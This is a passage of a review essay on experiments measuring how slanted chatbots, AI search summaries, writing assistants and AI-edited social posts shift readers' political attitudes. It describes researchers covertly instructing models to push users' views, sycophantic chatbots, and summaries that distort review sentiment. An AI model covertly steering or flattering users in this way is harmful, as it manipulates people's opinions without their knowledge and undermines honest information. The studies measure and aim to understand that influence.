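In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a slant still has an effect when users can ask a chatbot for more detail, object or change the subject. They had 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans talk with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They added hidden text to each message to make the model liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants had to send at least three messages and sent five on average.

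In the first task, participants learned about two obscure subjects, one that liberals usually support and one that conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than an ordinary marriage. They mostly used the chatbot like a search engine, and 81% opened by asking what the subject was.

On conservative subjects, Democrats who used the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of a more supportive shift, compared with Democrats who used the neutral model. Republicans who used the liberal model had about 2.2 times the odds of a less supportive shift. On liberal subjects, the conservative model reduced support in both parties, and the odds of a less supportive shift were about four times as high as with the neutral model. People therefore moved against their own party's usual position, although few probably had firm views on these subjects.

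The conservative model did not detectably raise Republicans' support for conservative subjects, probably because they already agreed. The liberal model did not detectably raise either party's support for liberal subjects, because the supposedly neutral model had already moved both parties in that direction. The comparison therefore measures only the effect of the added instructions beyond that of the model's ordinary answers.

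In the second task, each participant played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They sent their plan to the model for feedback and revised it. Democrats who used the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and welfare by 2.7, and raised veterans' services by 5.5 and public safety by 3.0. Republicans who used the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Nearly half of the participants asked the model for its opinion, so these results are more about people taking advice than people reading an answer.

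Knowing about AI may offer some protection against a slant, but the evidence is thin. On conservative subjects, Democrats who rated their knowledge of AI above average moved differently from other Democrats, which Fisher and colleagues interpret as a smaller effect of the slant. But they describe AI knowledge as a control variable, which shows whether knowledgeable people moved in a different direction overall. To show protection, they would have to test whether the gap between the slanted and neutral models shrinks as knowledge increases. They treat the finding as a hypothesis, partly because people who know more about AI may differ from others in many ways.

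In *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), participants read about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates instead of choosing one. Four groups received information that either favoured or opposed the system, in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. The slant of the information strongly affected attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller effect of its own. Every group received slanted information, so the experiment measures how much the groups differed, not how far each moved from its starting point.

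Participants who had already encountered ranked-choice voting were less susceptible to both the slant and the sycophancy. Those who already trusted AI more were also less susceptible to the slant, the reverse of what Xu and colleagues found. But people who believed machines are inherently more objective were more susceptible. A general question about trust may measure both this belief and familiarity with AI's limits, so trust alone is a poor predictor of who will be persuaded.

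### Writing with a slanted assistant

Some of the strongest evidence comes from a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph about whether social media is good for society, some with help from a slanted AI assistant. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with the slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without help. They were also more likely to say that they held the same opinion.

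Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this work in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), with two experiments on 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. One group wrote without help, and another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring the tests. A third group read a static list of the model's arguments before writing.

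People who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote without help. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list. The list is the closer comparison for synthesised answers, whose users mostly read, so the half-point shift is probably too high an estimate for them.

Participants did not have to accept the model's suggestions for their attitudes to shift. About 30% of those who saw suggestions never accepted one, yet their attitudes were still closer to the model's position. Self-selection is unlikely to explain this, since people who reject every argument for standardised tests are more likely to oppose the tests than support them.

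The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. Participants moved from their earlier positions towards the model's, while the control group did not.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues suggest that these shifts may occur because writers adjust their opinions to match what they wrote, or infer their opinions from it. Neither process would affect someone who only reads an answer. They also propose that the suggestions may have made one side's arguments easier to recall, which could happen to readers too. The experiments cannot separate these explanations.

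### Noticing the slant and being warned about it

Most people who received slanted suggestions in the 2026 writing experiments considered the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, 54% of those who used a slanted model recognised its bias. Those participants shifted about as much as the ones who did not, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

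People may also judge a model's bias by whether it agrees with them. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which participants tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased, even though the sycophantic ones had made their attitudes more extreme. User complaints would therefore be a poor way to find slants that users agree with.

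In the second writing experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift.

A later experiment did find an effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example, that rent control increases the supply of good affordable housing. GPT-4.1, instructed to stay truthful, tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation.

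Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version added facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Another group read only that AI systems can be biased, with no party named.

| Message before the conversation | Change in agreement with the belief (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
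|---|---|---|
| None | −1.20 | – |
| Biased against your party | −0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with facts and a photograph of Altman | −0.86 | 28% |

Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion more than the general one. Participants who saw the stronger warning wrote and argued more, so they were resisting the model rather than just ignoring it.

Differences in the warnings' content may explain why these worked and the earlier ones did not. Being told that a model is biased against their party gives people a reason to argue with it, which they can do in a conversation but not while finishing an essay. Sample size could also matter. If the second writing experiment produced a shift of about half a point, a warning that cut it by a quarter would reduce it by only 0.12 points, which is easy to miss with 1,097 people spread over several groups.

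Even with the stronger warning, almost three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained. The warning also made people less receptive to arguments that most economists would endorse. A warning that makes users sceptical of everything a model writes would reduce the influence of its accurate corrections as well as its slant.

### Compared with chatbots instructed to persuade

Experiments with chatbots whose only task is to persuade provide a benchmark for these results. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

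A separate study in *Nature* assigned more than 2,000 Americans to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that voters in three countries moved towards the candidate they liked less.

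Dividing each shift by the distance between the ends of its scale allows a rough comparison.

| What participants saw or used | Average shift | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted summary on a search page | 0.38 to 0.40 out of 5 | 8% |
| Slanted writing suggestions | Nearly 0.5 out of 4 | About 12% |
| Persuasive message of 200 words | 6.1 to 6.9 out of 100 | 6–7% |
| Persuasive conversation on a political issue | 9.4 out of 100 | 9% |
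| Conversation about a presidential candidate | 3.9 out of 100 | 4% |

A summary slanted only by its choice of facts moved attitudes about as far as a message written to persuade. The topics probably explain part of this, because many people have weaker opinions about artificial sweeteners than about immigration or Donald Trump, and weak opinions are easier to change. The experiments also used different scales, so their ranking is unreliable where the percentages are close.

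Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than static messages. In contrast, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring a message to the reader was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment was larger and could detect smaller differences, but it also found little benefit from tailoring, which added 0.43 points.

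Telling the model to supply facts and evidence was the most effective instruction, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. This matters for synthesised answers because they consist largely of factual claims. In the conversations, accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to supply facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. The number of claims supporting one side seems to matter more than whether they are false, so a slanted answer could persuade readers and still pass a fact-check.

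Hackenburg and colleagues estimate the largest effects for a system that combines the most persuasive conditions. It would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they initially disagreed, and about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. These figures describe a system built to change minds, so they are a poor guide to the effects of ordinary answers.

### Persistence, demand effects and forced exposure

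The search-page, slanted-chatbot and writing experiments measured opinions soon after exposure. Evidence on how long a shift lasts comes mainly from Hackenburg and colleagues, who contacted participants again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained, so a nine-point shift would shrink to three or four points. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the effect of a brief look at a search summary might fade sooner.

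Repeated exposure could offset some of the fading. Suppose a person receives slanted answers once a month, each exposure adds the same shift, and 40% of the accumulated effect remains by the next month. The total would level off at 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the shift from a single exposure. No experiment described here tested whether repeated shifts add up.

Some of the immediate change may also be a demand effect, in which participants guess what the researchers want and answer accordingly. The risk is high when people answer the same question shortly before and after a conversation, as in Fisher and colleagues' work. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the *Nature* experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which could have made some more compliant and others more resistant.

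Williams-Ceci and colleagues guarded better against this problem. They mixed the main questions with unrelated ones and, in the second experiment, measured participants' original opinions weeks earlier. Most participants also failed to notice the slant, which makes it less likely that they were deliberately reporting the opinion it favoured. Politeness towards the researchers is also unlikely to fully explain the effects that remained after a month in the persuasion experiments.

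Forced exposure is a larger obstacle to applying the results to everyday use, because researchers pay participants to look at material they might otherwise ignore. Xu and colleagues compared everyone assigned a summary with everyone assigned none, so their averages include people who skipped the summary. But participants still had to browse a page they had not searched for, with fictitious sources and broken links. If half of real searchers ignored the summary and the other half responded like the participants, the average shift in attitudes would fall from about 0.4 points to 0.2.

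The effect could also be stronger when people choose what to search for. Someone who wants to know whether raw milk is safe may read the summary more carefully than a paid participant, and may know less about the subject. Long political conversations, however, are less likely without payment. Participants in the UK experiments could stop after two turns and still be paid. They continued for seven on average, but they had already set aside time for a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up such demanding discussions in ordinary life.

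## Whether ordinary answers move readers

Most people who ask a chatbot about the minimum wage just want information, and nobody has instructed the chatbot to persuade them. The decisive test of everyday influence must therefore use a model with the slant it had when its developer released it, and readers who are only seeking information. Experiments that induce a slant don't meet the first condition, and those in which people ask for advice or argue with a chatbot don't meet the second.

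*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper on this question. It covers language models' political leaning and their influence on voters, but is now mainly of historical interest because companies have replaced the models of that period.

### Informing a reader and biasing one

An answer informs a reader when it changes their opinion through relevant facts that a fair account would also have given. It biases a reader when its choice of facts, emphasis or wording leads them to an opinion that a fair account would not have produced. One answer can do both. Let P be the reader's opinion before the answer, A the opinion after it, and F the opinion the same reader would have reached after a fair account. Then:

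A − P = (F − P) + (A − F)

The left side is the whole attitude shift. On the right, F − P is the part due to information and A − F is the part due to bias. Suppose a reader's support for a higher minimum wage is 4 out of 10, a fair account would raise it to 5, and a chatbot's answer raises it to 5.5. The shift is 1.5 points, of which 1 is information and 0.5 is bias. If the chatbot's answer had left the reader at 4, there would be no shift, but the bias would be −1. So whether a reader's attitude shifts doesn't show whether the answer was biased.

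Nobody can observe F directly, because a person who has read one account cannot read the other without being influenced by the first. Researchers have to use a substitute, such as an encyclopedia article, a web search or an organised public debate, and each of these may have its own slant. Testing readers' knowledge does not solve the problem, because someone who learns three true facts from the same side of the minimum-wage debate will score higher on a test of those facts and may still end up with a biased opinion.

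### Default summaries compared with Wikipedia

The study that came closest to a decisive test is *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026). Its 1,912 participants resembled the US population on several characteristics. Each read short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and of a 1968 campaign by student groups called the Third World Liberation Front, which led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

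The accounts came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote three versions. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to act as a "historian and teacher". For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it political opinions drawn from survey data. All the accounts were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events.

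| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference in standard deviations (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The default summaries had about half the effect of those with a deliberate liberal framing, and about the same size of effect as those with a conservative framing, which shifted readers in the opposite direction. A difference of 0.10 is small, equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step along the scale and the other nine not moving.

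The estimate is also imprecise. If the four groups were the same size, the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19. The true effect could be close to zero or close to that of the liberal version.

When Shu and colleagues looked at liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any group. The liberal version moved all three groups by 0.18 to 0.21 points. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives, moving them 0.17 points to the right.

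The experiment detected no effect within any of the three groups, but it could easily have missed one because splitting the sample left far fewer people in each comparison. If each group held a third of the readers and the default summaries moved everyone by 0.10 points, the experiment would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the shift in any given group, and would have missed it in all three nearly half the time. The researchers' Bayesian analysis moderately supported there being no effect in each group, which is hard to reconcile with the overall effect, since the average cannot move unless some readers do. The overall result is better evidence of whether default summaries matter, but the experiment was too small to show which readers they affect.

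The Wikipedia baseline also reflects choices, since volunteer editors decide which events to mention, whose demands to quote and how to describe the outcome. Every group read some account, so the gap of 0.10 could mean that GPT-4o moved readers to the left, that Wikipedia moved them to the right, or both. The two texts can also differ in clarity or vividness, which could affect readers apart from any political slant. A group that read nothing would have shown where opinions started, and a second encyclopedia would have shown how much two reputable human accounts differ.

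The instruction to act as a historian is another small departure from ordinary use. Shu and colleagues found that the liberal framing persisted when they gave GPT-4o a simpler instruction, and that it appeared in summaries of many similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans. Those checks examined the texts, not their effect on readers. The evidence on readers comes from two protests, so it is still unknown whether a default account of a tax reform or a border dispute would shift opinion in the same way.

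Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) quotes Daniel Karell, the senior author, calling the effects "modest" and suggesting that they could compound in people who often use chatbots for facts. The suggestion about compounding is conjecture, because the experiment measured opinions after a single sitting.

### Chatbots compared with web search

Web search is a natural comparison for chatbots because people who don't ask a chatbot will often search the web. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) began with a survey of 2,499 UK adults just after the July 2024 general election. About 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote.

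The researchers then ran a randomised trial with 1,147 people. Some used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral, and the others used a search engine. Each person researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19), and the other two served as a comparison. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale before and after the research.

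Researching the statements raised belief in the true ones and lowered belief in the false ones, and the effects were almost the same size whether people used a chatbot or search. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes and search users about 20. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, report a similar pattern from two US experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no internet help, but not substantively more than people who used Google.

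The UK trial also measured opinions. After researching a topic, people agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones. The shift was again about the same for chatbot and search users, so the trial offers no sign that the chatbots added a slant beyond what people find by searching. Without the search group, the shift could easily have looked like an effect of the chatbots' left-leaning default.

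But a match with search does not establish that either source was fair, because the trial cannot separate two explanations. The facts about these four topics may support the progressive statements more often, in which case both groups were informed. Or web pages and chatbots may lean the same way politically, which is plausible because the models learned from web pages, in which case both groups were biased to a similar degree.

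The comparison between chatbots and search is also imprecise. The estimated effect of research on political opinions was 0.23, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.16. Chatbots could therefore have shifted opinions by anywhere from about half as much as search did to about two-thirds more. An effect as small as the one Shu and colleagues measured might have gone undetected.

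In a second trial, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be sycophantic or persuasive and found that neither instruction changed the results. This seems to contradict the large persuasive effects in other experiments. The analysis may have hidden an effect, because the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, and opposite shifts in opinion could cancel out when averaged over all participants. People with a research task may also ask narrow factual questions that leave little room for argument.

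Readers absorb mistakes from a prominent answer. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) compared ordinary search links, an AI Overview and a conversational assistant on health questions. Participants answered correctly less often when the AI Overview contained a wrong answer. Earlier research found a similar effect with the snippets that search engines display above their results. Health questions have correct answers, though, so this is evidence about trust in the format and only weak evidence about contested opinions.

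### Compared with organised public debate

A deliberative poll tries to find out what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue properly. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) judges the influence of chatbots against the results of such polls, using the opinions after deliberation as a proxy for F in the notation above.

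The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, voting rules, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. They then had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six models, among them GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed one of 12 policy topics, and the rest talked about travel. Policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Nobody told the models to persuade, so any slant was close to their default. But participants were told to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner, which goes beyond looking something up.

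About 44% of those who discussed policy reported that the chatbot had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers changed by an average of 0.94 points for the general political proposals and 1.30 points for the proposals about chatbots. These averages count changes in either direction, so they include the ordinary variation that occurs when people answer the same question twice.

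Support for proposals tended to shift in the same direction in the chatbot conversations as in the deliberative polls, and this relationship was statistically significant for both sets of proposals. It did not appear among people who had talked with a chatbot about travel, so chatbot use alone does not explain it. The six models had very similar effects on opinions, although participants rated GPT-5 as less accurate and less enjoyable than most of the others.

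Hewitt and colleagues argue that a chatbot's influence is more likely to be beneficial if it moves opinion in similar directions to deliberation. People who disagree about taxes will probably also disagree about which way a chatbot should move opinion on them, but they might agree on a fair procedure for changing minds. In deliberation, people hear opposing views and expert evidence, and they change their minds for reasons they can endorse. If a chatbot moves people in similar directions, that is some reason to think it informs them.

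This standard is open to several objections, some of which the researchers raise. Someone has to select the briefing materials and experts, so the standard, like Wikipedia, reflects people's choices. It also rests on Western democratic ideals and American participants. Polls go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A chatbot might have better information than the poll's organisers did, in which case a departure from the poll would be an improvement. And two processes can push opinion the same way even if one gives reasons and the other uses flattery.

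A correlation also cannot detect a constant lean. Suppose deliberation moves opinion on three proposals by +1, 0 and −1, where positive numbers are moves to the left, and a chatbot moves it by +1.5, +0.5 and −0.5. The correlation is 1, but the chatbot has moved people half a point further left than deliberation did on every proposal. To rule this out, a study would have to score each proposal by the side it favours and compare the sizes of the shifts as well as their pattern. Even if the shifts matched fully, both could reflect the same slant if the people who prepare briefing materials share an outlook with the people who wrote much of the training text.

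One difference was that the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but stayed about the same after the chatbot conversations. Opinions as a whole spread out slightly after those conversations, with their standard deviation rising by about 0.1, but not significantly more than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that sycophancy might be responsible, since a chatbot is more likely than a stranger of the other party to tell people what they want to hear.

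### What a shopping decision can show

The largest effect of an unrequested change in an answer comes from a study of product review summaries. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that language models changed the sentiment of the reviews they summarised in 26.5% of cases. Seventy people then read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or summaries of those reviews. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The university calls this a 32% increase, but it is an increase of 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms.

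The slant was a default in that nobody asked the models for a more positive account, but the researchers deliberately picked examples with extreme changes, such as a negative review that became positive. The 32 points are therefore the effect of a model's worst distortions rather than of a typical summary. If every summary with changed sentiment had that effect in the same direction, the average over all summaries would be about 8.5 points.

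The changes went both ways. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that GPT-3.5 made 7.9% of product reviews more positive and 8.1% less positive. For most of the models, including GPT-3.5, the most common change was from positive to neutral. A shopper who relied on many such summaries might be no more inclined to buy overall, but would still make some bad purchases.

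Some of these changes may not be distortions. One reviewer praised a tablet at length, complained about its storage and then returned it. The researchers' classifier rated the review as neutral and the summary as negative, but a summary that stresses the return arguably tells a buyer what they most need to know. A referee of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, the published version, objected that the measure allows only one label for texts that mix praise and criticism. When another referee asked why the study had left out Gemma and Qwen models, the researchers added Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 27B. These newer models changed the sentiment of product reviews in 27.8% and 26.5% of cases respectively, more often than GPT-3.5 did.

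For political opinion, the experiment supports a limited point, that people who have only a summary to go on will act on its tone. A shopper considering an unfamiliar radio usually has little to lose, and lacks the earlier opinion, group loyalty and years of other information that someone brings to reading about abortion, where more is at stake. The shopping result probably applies best to subjects people have never considered, such as an obscure local ballot measure. Readers may take their first impression of the measure from one short text, but they are stating a preference about a law that will also bind others, and friends, parties and newspapers may weigh in before the vote.

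### Whether the subject comes up at all

All these experiments presented people with a topic. In ordinary use, a slanted answer can only move someone who raises the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how often that happens. They built their own chatbot service and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of those people to groups for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other groups used the chatbot without those instructions.

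The experiment induced the slant, so it did not test default answers. Any influence from the chatbot's ordinary answers would have affected all the groups alike, so comparing them could not reveal it. For scale, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a separate group that had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Much of the difference arises because these topics rarely come up. The researchers chose basic income because it connects to everyday topics like jobs and money, and they added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Even so, the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the service and abortion in 0.04%. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which about 5.75% of American conversations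 with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have roughly one such conversation every two weeks.

People who did encounter the argument moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, so rarity is not the whole explanation. A remark about basic income in the middle of an answer about budgeting is easy to ignore. Someone who asks about basic income directly will get a fuller answer and is probably paying more attention.

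A smaller experiment on the same service is closer to that situation. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account of its pros and cons. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, and a gap of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The effect was about as large as the difference Shu and colleagues found between default summaries and Wikipedia. The participants still had a task to complete, and the favourable slant was deliberate, but the result makes it more believable that a requested answer could shift opinions by that much, and suggests that some of the shift can last.

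A field test of default answers would need a comparison group that gets its information from another source. Researchers could give some people an unmodified chatbot and others an ordinary search engine, let both groups use them freely for several months, and compare their opinions on the subjects they chose to look up. In 2025, Luettgau and colleagues wrote that field data linking chatbot use to later attitudes were extremely sparse.

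### How far the findings reach current models

GPT-4o and the similarly old models in the UK trials are no longer current. Readers probably still absorb some of the slant in a factual account, because that depends mostly on how people read. The direction and size of the effect now depend on the slant in current models' answers, and recent measurements suggest that those answers may not lean left as GPT-4o's did.

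*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on 107 neutrally worded issues from the Swedish election. Most of GPT's responses were neutral or ambivalent on 77 issues. Grok's responses were mainly one-sided in favour of the proposal on 50 issues, and DeepSeek's on 38. No model was mainly opposed on any issue. "In favour" means agreeing with the proposal as written, whichever party it came from, so Grok's text might move a reader left on one issue and right on the next.

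A model's political lean can also depend on the type of question. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found that 66 models gave left-leaning answers to a Swiss policy questionnaire, but nine leading models did not show the same lean when they voted on 48 real Swiss referendums. Two of the nine voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. A reader who asked either of those two about a specific reform would be more likely to be pushed towards keeping things as they are.

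The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) provides the closest look at what users receive. In the last days before the November midterms, 160 Americans in five states put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, with the memory feature on and off. In these preliminary results, memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The difference seemed to lie in what the answers emphasised, since sources and tone barely changed. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

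The audit did not measure readers' opinions. If such answers affect readers as much as the historical summaries did, any one answer would shift their opinions very little. Answers that match each user's politics can move Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions and leave the average opinion unchanged. Researchers would therefore have to record each person's party beforehand and test whether the gap between the parties grows, as Hewitt and colleagues did.

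## How small shifts spread through populations and back into the web

The experiments on ordinary answers found small shifts. For example, readers of default summaries differed from readers of Wikipedia by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Whether such shifts matter for a whole population depends largely on whether they are in the same direction.

Suppose 10,000 people each ask a different acquaintance about the minimum wage, and each acquaintance misleads them by 5 points on a 100-point scale, in a random direction. The errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical average error of about 5/√10,000, or 0.05 points. If all 10,000 people instead believe one model that misleads them by only 1 point, always in the same direction, the average error is 1 point, 20 times as large. Adding more people reduces the average error only in the first case.

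### How many people get political information this way

Far more people read AI search summaries than ask a chatbot about politics. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) covers both habits, and *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) covers the weeks before the November midterms. The table adds figures from the Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025) and *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), and from Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*.

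| Survey date | Place | What people reported | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Six countries | Saw an AI search answer in the past week | 54% | Reuters Institute |
| August 2025 | US | See AI search summaries often or extremely often | 45% | Pew Research Center |
| February 2026 | US | Read AI search summaries | 60% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| February 2026 | US | Use chatbots to get news | 13% | Gottfried and colleagues |
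| March 2026 | US | Use chatbots to learn about a current issue | 23% | Verasight |
| 2026 | Global average | Use chatbots for news each week | 10% | Reuters Institute |
| October 2026 | US | Are using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% | Van Green |

In the 2025 survey, weekly exposure to AI search answers was 70% in Argentina, 64% in the UK and 61% in the US. Those answers could be about anything, from recipes to tax policy, so the figures are an upper limit on political exposure. The chatbot figures depend on what respondents are asked, since someone may ask a chatbot about a tariff without thinking of it as election research.

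These users depend on a few companies. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT and about a quarter use Gemini, while no more than about one in ten use Grok or Claude.

*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% of registered US voters surveyed in May expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, and argues that even a group this small could decide a close race. Its votes would have to shift mostly in one direction. If chatbots led one in 100 of the 8% in Van Green's survey to switch from one party to the other, and these people voted at the same rate as everyone else, the margin between the parties would change by 0.16 percentage points, enough to decide only the closest contests. Undecided voters were also less likely than others to expect to use a chatbot, at 9%.

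### What happens to a post that a model improves

People also read model-written text in posts from friends and strangers. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a model edits such posts. Two workshops at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted the work in 2026, according to *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026).

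The researchers gave nine models short human-written texts on 13 topics. The models were told to improve Twitter posts or turn single-sentence arguments into posts, while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. Five classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with texts that people had labelled. Together, the classifiers correctly classified 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the arguments.

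The edits shifted posts in consistent directions on most topics. They generally favoured feminism, gun control and legal marijuana, and went against atheism and the death penalty. The table shows how often an edited text took the opposite side from the original, for Google's Gemma 3 12B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Topic | Gemma, against to for | Gemma, for to against | GPT, against to for | GPT, for to against |
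|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion (Twitter posts) | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Minimum wage | 10.2% | 1.8% | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

Some reversals happen because the model misreads the post. One post called cracking ice "SO ALARMING" and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A Ministral model took the alarm literally and replaced the hashtag with one calling for climate action. Few users would publish a post that contradicts their views, so Tsirtsis and colleagues left reversals out of their main analysis. The remaining edits still leaned the same way. For example, a mildly feminist post's score rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

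A left-leaning bias in the model explains only part of the pattern. Gemma's edits made Twitter posts more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The models may partly have been replacing hostility with enthusiasm, which would make a post attacking either politician look more supportive. However, when the researchers added conservative instructions, Gemma's shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed, so the scores also respond to political stance.

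A model's stated opinions are a poor predictor of its edits. The correlation between them was 0.41, and the models expressed a positive opinion of atheism but tended to edit posts against it.

### How an edit can spread through a network

Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled a network in which the AI alters each person's opinion before others receive it. They extended the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard description of how people combine their original opinion with those of others:

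xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ × xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) × Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ × f(xⱼ(t))

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion after t rounds, from 0 to 1, and λᵢ is their stubbornness, the weight they keep on their original opinion. Wᵢⱼ is the share of person i's attention that goes to person j, and each person's shares add up to 1. The function f is the AI's edit. Its simplest form, f(x) = m × x + (1 − m) × ν, moves every post part of the way towards a fixed opinion, ν. When m is 1, there is no editing.

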